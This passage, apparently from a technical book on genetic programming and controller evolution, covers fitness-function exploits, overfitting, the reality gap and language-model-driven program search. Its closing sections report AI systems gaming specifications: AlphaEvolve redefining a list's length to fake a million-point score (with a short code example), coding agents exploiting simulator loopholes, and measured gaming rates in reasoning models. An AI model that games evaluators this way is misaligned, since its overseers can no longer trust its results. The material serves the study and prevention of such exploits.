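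A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop programs that would run forever. GenProg then produced programs that went to sleep and never woke up. A sleeping program performs no calculations, so it can wait for a week without using a second of processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped these programs.

Lehman and colleagues class all three as badly specified fitness functions, separately from the software bugs that Sims and Feldt ran into. The difference is slight here, because the sorting test ran as written and could be called either an incomplete specification or a bug. It matters little to the person running the search, because in both cases the broken programs score well until somebody corrects the evaluator.

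### How to tell that the evaluator is wrong

Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good too soon for a problem he believed was hard. The experimenters with the deleted files saw the same warning sign. A sudden high score is a reason to check the evaluator, but it doesn't prove the evaluator is faulty. In the artificial ant problem, a single mutation can raise the score from 24 to a perfect 89 even when the evaluator is correct.

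Babak Hodjat once suspected a bug in his scoring code, but it was a false alarm. He was testing an evolutionary system on a multiplexer problem, in which a program has to learn which of several input signals to pass on. Some evolved solutions had fewer rules than the task seemed to need, so he checked one against every possible input. It was correct each time. The order in which the system applied the rules carried some of the information, so the solution needed fewer of them. Testing every case isn't possible for a robot or an aircraft.

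Physics offers a better check. To stop an aircraft, the brakes have to take away all its energy, and the energy they remove equals force times distance. If air resistance and friction in the wheels are ignored, the average force is therefore at least

88,100,000 J ÷ 335 m ≈ 263,000 N

for an aircraft that arrives with the most energy allowed. If a simulator reports that such an aircraft stopped in time and that the peak force was lower than 263 kN, the simulator is wrong, whatever the controller did. A few lines of code could have applied this rule to every landing. The same accounting would have exposed Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots, which gained energy that no muscle or motor had supplied.

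One can also rerun the best controllers with a shorter time step. Real movement should hardly change, but an exploit that depends on the step usually will. For the weight that bounces ten times a second, halving the step cuts the false growth in energy from a factor of 51 to about 7. This test takes little extra computation because only the few best controllers are rerun. It would not have detected Feldt's overflow, which did not depend on the step length.

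Some faults slow the search down. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen used neuroevolution to control a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. A change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they saw it turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which swung the whole robot round a little. It repeated this until it reached the target. The networks had evolved to manage without the main motor, so checking only whether the arm reached the target would not have revealed the fault.

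Correcting one error may lead the search to another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find unusual low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They had carefully checked their formula for the forces between atoms, but the best arrangement that evolution found had all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the formula, the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

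### Looking for faults on purpose

All these searches uncovered errors that their authors had missed, so evolution can evidently be used to test software. Lehman and colleagues report that the overflow gave Feldt this idea, and that researchers later recognised his work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies methods such as evolutionary search to problems in building software.

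This kind of testing is one-sided when it is a by-product of ordinary evolution, though, because selection favours programs that exploit errors that improve the score. If the simulator had doubled the force instead of setting it to zero, the programs would have evolved to brake more gently and might have run out of tape more often. The result would not have looked like an exploit, and Feldt might have concluded only that the task was hard.

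A tester can remove this bias by making the fault itself the goal. In the brake example, one could evolve landings instead of controllers, and score each landing by the size of the discrepancy

| energy lost by the aircraft − recorded force × distance, added up over the landing |

A correct simulator would keep this close to zero for every mass, speed and brake pressure. The search would look for the combination that makes it largest, and an overflow would stand out immediately.

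Feldt's thesis reviews tools that other researchers had built on this principle. Nigel Tracey and colleagues searched for inputs that a program's specification allowed but that made it give a forbidden result, and guided the search by how close each input came to doing so. A related version found inputs that triggered run-time errors in a real safety-critical system. Christoph Michael and Gary McGraw tried several search methods for reaching every branch of a program. A genetic algorithm did best on 2,046 lines of autopilot code, and purely random testing did worst as programs became more complex.

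Evolution can also reveal problems in the requirements. Feldt, in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined 400 evolved brake controllers for this purpose. Some were gentler on the pilot but ran out of tape more often, while others did the opposite, which suggested that the two requirements conflict. None of the 400 exceeded the limit on cable force. Feldt took this as a hint that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. A broken check could also produce this result, so before buying a weaker cable, an engineer would be wise to give the simulator a force of 400 kN and confirm that it reports a violation.

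For his thesis, Feldt built a tool called WiseR that evolves tests while a programmer is still writing the code. It assembles tests from small pieces and favours those that produce something new, such as an error message or a type of result that hasn't appeared before. The programmer looks at the tests and marks the results as right or wrong. Because the tool rewards novelty, nobody has to specify in advance what a fault looks like.

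Feldt demonstrated WiseR on a short function that finds the largest item in a list. WiseR soon tried an empty list, and the function crashed. The specification required the answer to be an item from the list, which is impossible if the list is empty, so the programmer had to decide what the function should do. GenProg's sorting tests had also omitted this case. WiseR then found a list of two numbers for which the function returned the smaller one, because the loop stopped one item too early. Feldt had planted this mistake for the demonstration. Both finds are useful, but a competent tester would probably have tried such lists anyway, and Feldt did not compare the tool with random testing.

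## Controllers that work only under test conditions

An evaluator can measure the right thing without errors and still select a controller that fails when conditions change, because the score reflects only the trials that were run. If every trial used the same map and starting position, a program that happens to suit them gets a perfect score, whatever it would do elsewhere. Overfitting here means that a program does the task in every trial that counted towards its score but fails when the starting position, the map, the noise or the robot's body is different.

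Overfitting differs from an exploit such as Krčah's somersaulting pole because an overfitted program often does exactly what the designer wanted during its trials. In those cases, watching the trials would reveal nothing wrong.

### An ant that loses the trail

Koza's perfect ant shows how small a change in conditions can make a controller fail. Whenever the ant finds no food ahead, it checks right, checks left and steps forward. This routine gets it round every corner of the Santa Fe trail because, after each gap, the food resumes either straight ahead or in a cell beside the line the ant is walking along.

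Suppose we remove the food at the first corner, (3,0), and the next piece on the trail, at (3,1). The ant eats the food at (1,0) and (2,0), walks into the empty corner, finds nothing on either side and continues east. The rows on both sides are now empty, so it circles the top row until its time runs out. Its score falls from 89 out of 89 to 2 out of 87. If we removed only the corner piece, the ant would still follow the trail.

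The program does sense food and follow it. It also depends on a fact about corners that no trial ever contradicted.

In *Evolving a generalised behaviour*, Kuscu (1998) argued that ants evolved only on the Santa Fe trail are unlikely to cope with other trails, and proposed separate trails for training and testing. Doucette used Kuscu's method to generate the test trails on which his ants selected for eating food lost 31% of their score. Those trails are somewhat smaller than the original but share many of its features, so the ants did badly even on fairly familiar trails.

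### Shifted obstacles

Chongstitvatana, in *Using Perturbation to Improve Robustness of Solutions Generated by Genetic Programming*, measured the same effect on a simulated robot that had to cross a cluttered area to reach a target. The area was 500 by 750 units and the robot had a radius of 5. Obstacles covered about a fifth of the ground, which at their average size makes roughly 250 of them. The program could move the robot forward one unit, turn it by 22.5 degrees and sense on which side the target lay. Its penalty was

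10,000 × final distance from the target + number of actions

Programs evolved in a single environment reliably reached the target there. Chongstitvatana then moved some of the obstacles 5 units in random directions and tested the programs in 1,000 altered environments for each level of disturbance. Moving one obstacle in ten made the programs fail about a third of the time, although most of the moved obstacles were probably not near the robot's route.

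The remedy was to score each program during evolution in several copies of the environment, each with 10% of its obstacles moved. Each row of this table averages 20 runs.

| Training environments | Success with 10% moved | Success with 30% moved | Different traces in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 43% | 24 |
| 5 | 65% | 42% | 26 |
| 10 | 74% | 49% | 36 |
| 20 | 83% | 66% | 50 |
| 50 | 93% | 81% | 96 |

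Training in five environments brought no improvement. Training in fifty cut the failure rate at the lower level of disturbance from 35% to 7%, but it took about 6 million trials per run instead of 125,000. Making the training environments differ more gave some of the benefit with fewer trials. With ten environments that each had half their obstacles moved, the success rates were 84% and 70%, slightly better than with twenty environments that differed less.

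A trace (last column) is the sequence of actions that one pass through the program produces. Chongstitvatana treats the set of traces from training as the program's experience. In tests with 10% of the obstacles moved, 72% of the traces from programs trained in a single environment had appeared in training, compared with 98% for programs trained in fifty. Across all the settings, this share had a correlation of 0.97 with the success rate. Chongstitvatana concludes that robust programs have a larger set of practised responses and reuse them more. But failure may also cause some of the unfamiliar traces, since a robot stuck against a moved obstacle is likely to produce them.

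### Adding noise

Adding noise, or random errors, to the sensors and motors also makes each trial different. Craig Reynolds tried this in a 1994 book chapter on evolving programs that steer a simulated vehicle past obstacles. Without noise, the evolved controllers were brittle.

Noise should help because it lets selection favor programs that correct their course over programs that don't. Suppose a route has 20 turns, and one program follows a fixed sequence of moves that only just clears each obstacle. If noise gives it a 5% chance of a collision at each turn, it completes the route only 36% of the time. A program that corrects its course as it goes, with a 0.1% chance of a collision per turn, completes it 98% of the time. Without noise, both programs would succeed every time and get the same score.

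Reynolds found that brittle solutions are easier to evolve, so discouraging them makes the problem harder. In the runs in that chapter, noise lowered the scores of brittle programs, but the search did not find a robust controller.

Noise also makes selection depend more on luck. If two programs have true average scores of 65 and 60, and noise varies each trial's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worse program scores higher 36% of the time after one trial each. Averaging over ten trials each reduces this to 13%, and over fifty to under 1%. Reynolds observed that evolution slows markedly when the variation from noise is as large as the real differences between programs.

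The choice of representation, meaning the form and primitives in which programs are written, mattered a great deal. In a second task, the vehicle had to follow a corridor. When programs could re-aim their distance sensors at every step, populations of 10,000 failed to solve the problem. Reynolds (1994), in *The difficulty of roving eyes*, describes a small restriction under which evolution still chose where the sensors pointed, but they stayed fixed throughout a controller's life. A population of 2,000 was then enough. Scores in the random first generation already gave some indication of which version would be harder, so comparing them could be a quick check before a long run.

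Chongstitvatana attributes Reynolds's more robust controllers to the simpler representation. The corridor experiments therefore support combining noise with a simpler representation, but can't show that noise alone would have been enough.

Simulated noise also has to resemble real noise. Simulators traditionally gave each sensor its own independent errors, but *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (Meeden, 1998) presents evidence that some groups of real sensors err together. If eight sensors each have random errors of 10 units and a controller averages their readings, independent errors mostly cancel and leave an error of about 3.5 units, while errors shared by all eight leave the full 10. A controller that relies on averaging would therefore work well in a simulator with only independent noise but much worse on the robot. Meeden's model mixes shared and independent noise.

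### Patterns nobody meant to include

Trials can contain a regularity that the designer never noticed. Kai Olav Ellefsen, one of the contributors to Lehman and colleagues' collection, evolved neural networks for agents that had to learn to eat food and avoid poison. Food and poison strictly alternated in the trials, and networks evolved that made the agent eat every other item instead of learning to distinguish the two. Such a network gets every item right in its trials, but only about half if the order is random.

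Charles Ofria, another contributor, tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs evolved that replicated slowly when they received those inputs and quickly otherwise.

GP controllers can ignore their sensors in a similar way. August (2009), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Scripted Mobile Robotics*, evolved corridor-following programs for the Antbot, a small robot with a rangefinder at each corner. The simulation had a straight corridor and a circular track. August expected some programs to drive a memorised route, so the evaluator halved the score of any program whose conditions contained no rangefinder reading.

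Some programs still evolved to follow memorised routes. August classed 19 of about 95 best-of-run programs as overfitted, mostly because they made no meaningful use of the rangefinders. One of them had a condition that was just a reading plus zero. August found that this condition was always true, so the reading didn't affect the robot, but including it was enough to avoid the penalty. The program repeated a fixed cycle of driving forward, backing up and turning clockwise, which was good enough for the simulated tracks.

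The penalty tested whether a reading appeared in the program, which is much easier to check than whether the reading affects what the robot does. A better test would be to run each program again with false rangefinder readings and see whether the robot's path changes. August suggested adding more simulated courses.

### The reality gap

A controller can also overfit to its simulator, which is another set of test conditions. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a real robot. Measuring it requires three scores for the same program. Suppose a program succeeds in 95% of the simulated trials it evolved on, 80% of new simulated trials and 60% of trials on the robot. The first drop of 15 points is overfitting to the trials, and only the further drop of 20 points is due to the difference between the simulator and the world.

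August's tests on a physical Antbot come closest to measuring how much performance GP programs lose on a real robot, but they don't separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of a changed environment. The experiments covered 15 combinations of methods and settings, and only three of the programs that August tried on the robot could navigate indefinitely without an emergency stop. Most of the others avoided obstacles on just one side, usually the left, which suits the clockwise track they evolved on. One program stopped at a wall, probably because the real corridor had a different width from the simulated one, and it might well have failed in a simulated corridor of the real width too.

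In the physical tests, one program with a score of over 2 million drove into the right-hand wall, although August had thought from reading its code that it looked like a fairly general solution with no obvious overfitting. The simulation was crude; its robot was square, for example, while the real one is about 1.5 times as long as it is wide. The best of the three successful programs still got around door frames, furniture, debris and people, so a crude simulation can produce a useful controller.

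### Evolving on the robot

Evolving on the physical robot avoids the reality gap because it needs no simulator. Nordin and Banzhaf did this with the tiny Khepera, which can bump into walls without harm. In *Evolving a behavior-based control architecture*, Ebner and Zell used a service robot over half a metre wide. It could do considerable damage, so they ended a trial whenever a sonar sensor detected something closer than 40 cm or the robot's casing touched an obstacle.

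The robot drove at 10 cm per second in a blocked-off piece of corridor about 1.6 by 6.3 m, and the program decided only whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The score rewarded survival and penalised turning mostly in one direction, to rule out driving in circles. Ebner and Zell evolved 75 programs for 50 generations and gave each program two trials of up to five minutes.

The run took 197 hours of robot time, spread over two months. It would have taken 625 hours if every trial had lasted five minutes, but the early programs crashed sooner. Average survival rose from 13 seconds in the first generation to 197 seconds in generation 40. Ebner and Zell had to keep changing the batteries, and they could do the experiment only once.

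The best program had 457 nodes and survived 8 of 10 further tests. With so few tests, its true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 97%. The tests also took place in the corridor where the program had evolved. Evolution on a real robot can overfit to one corridor, just as evolution in a simulator can overfit to one map.

Ebner and Zell had also run the experiment in simulation, 20 times for each setting. With one trial per program, 2 of the 20 runs produced a program that survived the full five minutes, compared with 6 runs with two trials and 8 with three. They conclude that Koza's wall-following experiment can be carried over to the real world with a suitable representation. However, the simulated and real runs were separate, and the experiment did not measure how much worse a program performs when moved from one to the other. In the real corridor, sonar beams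 sometimes glanced off a wall and the robot hit it without any sensor having registered it as close, a difficulty that simple simulators omit.

Learning on a real robot takes too long for more complicated tasks. Chongstitvatana cites earlier work with Polvichai on a robot arm that used a camera to reach for a target. Learning on the real arm would have taken an estimated 2,000 hours, so they evolved the programs in simulation. On the real arm, a moved obstacle or a single missed step could make a program fail.

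### Evolving before the transfer

Building a simulator from the robot's own measurements can make it more accurate. Orazio Miglino, Henrik Lund and Stefano Nolfi did this for the Khepera robot by recording its sensor readings at different positions around real objects. They evolved neural networks in the simulator, then moved them to the robot. Noise in the simulator reduced the drop in performance after the move, and a few more generations on the robot could make up for the rest. In *Evolving Controllers for Real Robots*, Walker, Garrett and Wilson (2003) surveyed work with physical robots and also saw particular advantages in evolving controllers in simulation first, then letting the robot continue to adapt while it works.

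Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, used a simulator that models only the features the behaviour needs and varies everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on an unrealistic detail therefore scores badly. Such a simulator is faster and easier to write, but the designer has to know in advance which features the behaviour needs.

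Cameras are harder to simulate than proximity sensors. *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception* (Martin, 2001) avoided the problem by evolving programs on recorded video. A robot drove through two buildings using sonar while its camera recorded. In six columns of each image, a person marked the lowest point that was not floor, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Martin then used GP to evolve programs that find this point, scoring them by how close they came to the person's marks.

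The first attempt, with 10,000 programs over 51 generations, failed. Its best result was only slightly better than a program that ignored the image and always gave the same answer. Martin then put a poor hand-written program into the starting population, and evolution reduced its error by a factor of 5.8, to an average of 2.4 pixels per column. In a second set of experiments, Martin restricted programs to scanning the image vertically, and evolution succeeded without a hand-written start. This restriction made the problem solvable, as fixing the sensors had in Reynolds's work.

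The recordings contained burned-out lights, image noise and the robot's own shadow, all of which a simulator might have left out, and the evolved programs coped with them. However, the programs treated a stripe of red carpet, which looked black to the camera, as an obstacle. Martin wrote navigation software by hand to use the evolved vision programs. The robot drove along one of the corridors using a program from the first set of experiments and avoided obstacles it had not encountered before, but Martin did not formally measure how often it failed.

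Recorded video removes the difference between simulated and real images, but it can't change in response to what the robot does. It can train a program to judge distances, but a program that chooses where to go would need images from places the robot never visited. Barate and Manzanera partly avoided this problem by recording the commands of a person who steered the robot away from the walls, then evolving programs to imitate those commands. The programs worked well in the corridor where the video was recorded and generalised to some extent. In their simulation experiments, vision programs with unrestricted structure behaved well where they had evolved but generalised very little.

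More recently, Adami and colleagues (2025) transferred task lists from simulation to the physical robot without further training. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about larger programs, because a short list of ready-made tasks leaves far less room for overfitting than a tree of several hundred nodes.

### What each remedy can catch

| Remedy | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
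| Varied trials during evolution | Dependence on one map, starting position or order of events | Any kind of variation the designer left out |
| Noise in sensors and motors | Dependence on exact distances and timing | Errors that always go the same way, such as a sensor that always reads too low |
| Held-out tests, on trials that evolution never used | Overfitting to the scored trials | Faults in a simulator that training and testing share |
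| Checks on the real robot | Missing physics and wrong assumptions about sensors | Rare failures, and places where nobody tested |

A designer needs both varied, noisy trials, which affect which programs evolve, and held-out tests and real-robot checks, which evaluate the programs that have evolved. Chongstitvatana's use of five training environments seemed a sensible precaution, and only the held-out tests showed that it had no benefit.

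A held-out test overestimates a program's success rate if it was also used to choose that program. Suppose 20 runs each produce a program with a true success rate of 80%, and the designer tests each one on 100 new trials and keeps the best. Luck alone will raise the winner's score to about 87%. An unbiased estimate requires another set of trials that was not used to make the choice. Held-out trials in the same simulator also cannot reveal the simulator's errors, no matter how many trials are run, as with Feldt's test landings.

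Barlow and Oh argue that controllers must be tested extensively in simulation before any transfer to aircraft or other vehicles that a bad controller could wreck. Experimenters usually run only a few real trials afterwards. A controller that fails once in 100 trials has a 90% chance of passing ten tests. An experimenter would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five minutes each, as in Ebner and Zell's corridor, those tests would take 25 hours of driving for a single program, and the result would apply only to similar conditions.

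## Language models as the source of program changes

Crossover and mutation change a program without regard to what its code does. A large language model, trained on a lot of human-written code, can make the changes instead. It receives a program with its score and returns an edited version intended to score higher. Joel Lehman and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2022, and Google DeepMind introduced a prominent later one, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem in words, a starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

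Systems differ in the details, but the basic loop is:

```
store the starting program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a parent and a few other programs from the store
    put their code, scores and trial records into a prompt
    get an edited program from the language model
    run it in the evaluator and record its score
    add it to the store
```

Systems that use a language model to change programs still work much like genetic programming. They store a population of executable programs, keep good code, and give higher-scoring programs more influence on later ones. Chance still plays a part, because a language model can return different edits for the same prompt.

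A language model's edits are better informed than random mutations. Mutation could give the gap-crossing ant a check to its left only by chance, but a language model that receives the code and a record of the ant's route could add one directly. (The ant would be a poor test of this, since solutions to such a well-known problem are probably in the training data.) The designer also no longer needs a fixed primitive set or closure, because the model writes in an ordinary programming language and can use anything that language offers. This makes more good programs possible, but it also creates more ways to interfere with the scoring.

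Each candidate program takes far longer to produce when a language model makes the changes. Koza's workstation bred and tested about 19 ant-control programs a second, while a language model may work for minutes on one edit. AlphaEvolve runs can still last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, but a recent controller study needed only 81 trials per run.

### A swimmer among cylinders

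In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a simulated fish-like swimmer. The swimmer starts downstream of four cylinders that stir the current into shifting eddies. It has to turn upstream and bring its head within three-quarters of a body length of a target among the eddies.

The swimmer's body bends at two joints, and the controller can set only the angular acceleration of each. It can read the direction and distance of the target over the last eight samples, the swimmer's speed, the joint angles, the forces from the water, the flow nearby and the positions of the cylinders. The starting program made the body undulate but had no information about the target, and the current carried the swimmer out of the simulated area.

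In each of 20 iterations, four copies of a coding agent received the same parent program, along with other controllers with their scores and pictures of the flow. A coding agent here is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, not a robot. Each copy returned one new controller, which a fixed evaluator tested in a fluid simulation. Including the starting program, that makes 1 + 20 × 4 = 81 simulations.

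The method keeps a population of controllers and a population of written lessons about controller design, which the coding agents inherit and revise. Lessons rise or fall in a chess-style ranking according to how the controllers written with them score against each other. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stays the same throughout.

The basic score s is minus the swimmer's average distance from the target, in body lengths, over a time limit of 300. If the swimmer arrives early, its distance on arrival counts for the remaining time. The search used an extended version:

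R = s − 0.2 × final distance + 0.2 × (duration / 300) + 2 if it arrives − 2 if the simulation becomes unstable

The last term removes any advantage of breaking the simulator. The duration term presumably discourages controllers that leave the area early, but as printed it also slightly rewards arriving late. A swimmer that arrives at time 34 gets about 0.02 for duration, while one that waits just outside the target zone and enters at the last moment gets almost 0.2 and loses very little elsewhere. The searches apparently didn't exploit this, since arrival times generally fell. Holding still in a current is probably harder for an undulating body than swimming straight in.

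The best controller of the run that Sun and colleagues examined most closely appeared in iteration 19 and has 244 lines. In outline:

```
keep a wave travelling down the body
bend towards the target
steer mostly in the half of each stroke that already moves the right way
if a large turn is still needed: add a temporary extra push
if the flow already helps the turn, or the joints are moving fast:
    reduce the extra push
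```

Sun and colleagues removed parts of this program and ran it from three different states of the flow:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Bending towards the target | Never arrived |
| Steering by half-strokes | Arrived about 13 time units later |
| Extra push | Arrived 3.6 time units later |
| Any one condition that reduces the push | Hardly any change |

The complete program takes about 34 time units in the original setting, so the first two parts clearly matter. The conditions in the last row look a little like bloat, because they were added late, when the program had grown to 7.3 times its starting length, and brought little measurable benefit. Sun and colleagues suggest that the conditions may help in combination with other code or in changing flows, but do not establish which parts make the controller robust.

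For comparison, they trained neural networks with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Gumin and colleagues also used. The networks first learned to imitate the starting program and then trained for 600 episodes. The evolved programs reached similar scores in far fewer trials, although this count leaves out the language model's own computing. Sun and colleagues then took five successful controllers of each kind and changed one feature of the task at a time, with three tests per feature:

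| Feature changed | Arrivals, evolved programs | Arrivals, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the target | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Position of the rear cylinders | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Number of cylinders | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Speed of the current | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The 244-line program reached its target in all 12 tests, which is strong evidence that it steers by feedback but weaker evidence that programs are better than networks. The networks trained with one target in one arrangement of cylinders, and nothing in that training penalised a memorised route. The comparison didn't include varied training trials, the usual remedy. The coding agents also worked from a single arrangement, but their instructions ruled out memorised routes, and they had a collection of published ideas about fish swimming and robot control. Searches without that collection were less reliable.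 All the tests ran in the simulator used for evolution, which Sun and colleagues had checked against published benchmarks. They have not tried a physical swimmer.

Their rules banned hidden clocks, random numbers and branching on the name of the test case. They call these shortcuts without explaining each one, but the reasons are easy to work out:

- Every trial in the search began from the same saved state of the flow. A program with a clock could therefore replay a fixed series of joint movements, like the list of 164 actions that would solve the ant trail.
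- Random numbers would make the score depend partly on luck, so the search could keep a controller for one lucky trial. If the random sequence repeated in every trial, it could also serve as a clock.
- A program that could read the name of the test case could hold a ready-made route for each case and would have nothing to use in a new one.

The instructions also forbade global variables that change during a trial, which a program could use to count steps and so build its own clock.

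### Flow control, gain tuning and robot arms

A search with a language model can work without a population. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had coding agents write controllers for 13 simulated tasks, mostly in fluids, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. Their system keeps a ledger of every attempt, including scores, failures and controllers that broke the rules. The coding agent reads the ledger and proposes new controllers, without a separate step to select parents.

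Each search had the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. The best program beat the best neural network on eight tasks, matched it on two and did worse on three. On one of those three, the cylinder with jets, Garnier and colleagues extended the trial from 80 steps to 400. The PPO network became unstable soon after step 80, while the program and another network kept working.

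The programs can be easy to adapt, and a person can read exactly what changed. One program damps waves in a falling film of liquid by measuring their shape upstream and firing its jets 11 steps later. To adapt it from five jets to ten, the coding agent changed only four kinds of constant, including the delay, which fell to 8 steps.

Garnier and colleagues prohibited coding agents from altering the simulator, copying it to look ahead, changing the reward or reading hidden variables. They warn that a coding agent may otherwise exploit loopholes in the simulator. They did allow controllers to use a clock, and their program for a rotating cylinder adds a small sine wave that depends on the time, which Sun and colleagues would have rejected. A regular rhythm may be a reasonable part of controlling a wake, so whether a clock is a shortcut depends on the conditions the controller has to handle.

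Narimani and Emami (2026), in *GA-Agent*, leave the breeding to an ordinary genetic algorithm. Each individual in its population is three numbers, the gains of a standard industrial controller:

output = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The genetic algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the squares of tracking error, settling time, overshoot and control effort. After each complete run, a language model receives the results and sets the population size, number of generations, range of gains and fitness weights for the next run. A designer would otherwise do this tuning by hand, as in the earlier example of the patrolling robot.

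Letting a language model change the weights would be risky if the same weighted sum also judged the result, because smaller weights lower the sum without improving the controller. Narimani and Emami therefore compare the runs with a separate cost that the model can't change:

cost = sum over the four measures of (achieved − target) / target

This score can favor a controller that misses a target over one that meets them all. A controller whose results are half the target value on three measures and double it on the fourth scores 3 × (−0.5) + 1 = −0.5, which beats the 0 of a controller that meets all four targets exactly. Narimani and Emami note this weakness and also count how many targets each controller meets. On eight simulated systems, including an aircraft and an underwater vehicle, their method met every target, usually within three runs. It needed a third fewer trials on average than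 a genetic algorithm with fixed settings.

In *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent operates simulated robot arms by writing short programs, looking at camera images of the result and revising the code. It practises each task in one scene, where it saves working procedures ("Skills") and notes on when they fail ("Lessons"). Li and colleagues then freeze these files and give them to a fresh copy of the agent in new scenes. The practice stage revises a single set of files, with no competing population.

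In matched scenes, the saved files raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.2%. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the gripper had reached the rings but often failed to lift them. A saved routine for gripping a ring by its rim helped raise successes on that task from zero to five out of five. Inserting a key failed every time, with or without the files.

Two comparisons suggest that refining the files contributed less than the practice. Giving the fresh copy the raw record of the practice session produced a success rate of 29.8%, almost the same as giving it the files. On 12 tasks, files from deliberately mismatched tasks raised success by 16.7 percentage points, and files from the right task raised it by 21.4. Much of what the practice produced was evidently general advice on handling the robot.

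| Study | What the language model changes | Population | What controls the robot or process afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Controller code and design lessons | Yes, of both | A fixed program |
| Garnier and colleagues | Controller code | No, a ledger of all attempts | A fixed program |
| Narimani and Emami | Settings and weights of a genetic algorithm | Yes, of controller gains | A fixed formula with three gains |
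| Li and colleagues | Robot programs, procedures and notes | No, one set of files | A language model that keeps writing code |

### What AlphaEvolve's users had to restate

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their own choice. The mathematicians came from universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on the results. The researchers interviewed them, collected messages from a shared discussion channel and logged every experiment. Two researchers then sorted the interviews and messages into themes.

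They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but give no rate. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. An invented version takes three lines of Python:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

If the evaluator scores a program by the length of the list it returns, an empty list of this type earns a million points. Copying the output into a plain list before measuring it would stop this particular trick. The evolved ants couldn't have done anything similar, because none of their five primitives could affect how the evaluator counted food. GenProg, which edits ordinary software, had already passed tests in equally unwelcome ways.

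Before a run, a "critique agent" (a language model with a list of known problems) checks the experiment for common flaws that allow reward hacking. Users found it helpful, and it identified common hacks in advance, but new ones still often appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well such tools work.

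The users also had to restate goals that were mathematically correct but gave the search too little feedback. One wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions did not show whether an attempt was getting closer, which is the bootstrap problem again. The user proposed partial scores for slicing most edges, but warned that a 99% solution can be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Other users added a second measure as a cross-check, such as the best score with no violations.

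Most participants expected to revise their experiments. They tried a setup on a small test, started short runs, looked at pictures of the results and restarted with a changed evaluator before committing to a run of several days. A designer of robot controllers could work the same way, using recordings of the robot instead of pictures. Checking the final result is harder for controllers, though. A computer can often confirm that a mathematical construction has the required properties, whatever program produced it, but a controller that passes every simulated trial may still fail on a different robot or in a different room.

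### Measured rates of gaming

The user study and the older collection of evolutionary anecdotes show that exploits happen, but not how often. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured rates by planting an opportunity for an exploit and counting the trials in which the model used it. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their tests did not involve evolution.

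They built eight settings and decided in advance what counted as gaming in each. In one, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. An automatic check accepts any answer in the right format, and inventing one counts as gaming. In another, a programming problem includes a test with a wrong expected answer, so code that passes every test counts as gaming. In a third, less direct setting, a customer service model must send each customer a link for rating its performance. The gaming rate is how much more often the model omits the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. If it omitted the link for 30% of hostile and 10% of friendly customers, the rate would be 20%.

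Every leading model in the main comparison gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking may be out of date.

The effect of training is probably more lasting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in all four, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rise was much larger in coding tasks than in others, which matters for searches that use these models to write programs. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the models before this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

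These rates can't directly fill the gap in the evolutionary record, because they measure how often a model takes an opportunity that somebody planted. An evolutionary search also depends on how many loopholes its evaluator has and how selection acts on them. Even a low rate can be a problem in a long search. If each new program independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploit, the formula used earlier for the bootstrap problem gives a search of 81 programs a 56% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per program is only one in 10,000, a search of 30,000 programs has a 95% chance. Selection then favours the exploit if it scores well, and later prompts may include it as an example of a good program.

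Instructions can reduce gaming. In the task with the empty file, telling the models to skip anything they couldn't solve brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A direct order not to use the exploit almost eliminated gaming in a sales task, where models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, but helped less with the faulty programming tests. These orders named the exact exploit, so AlphaEvolve's users usually couldn't have written them, because they learned of the exploits only after the search had found them.
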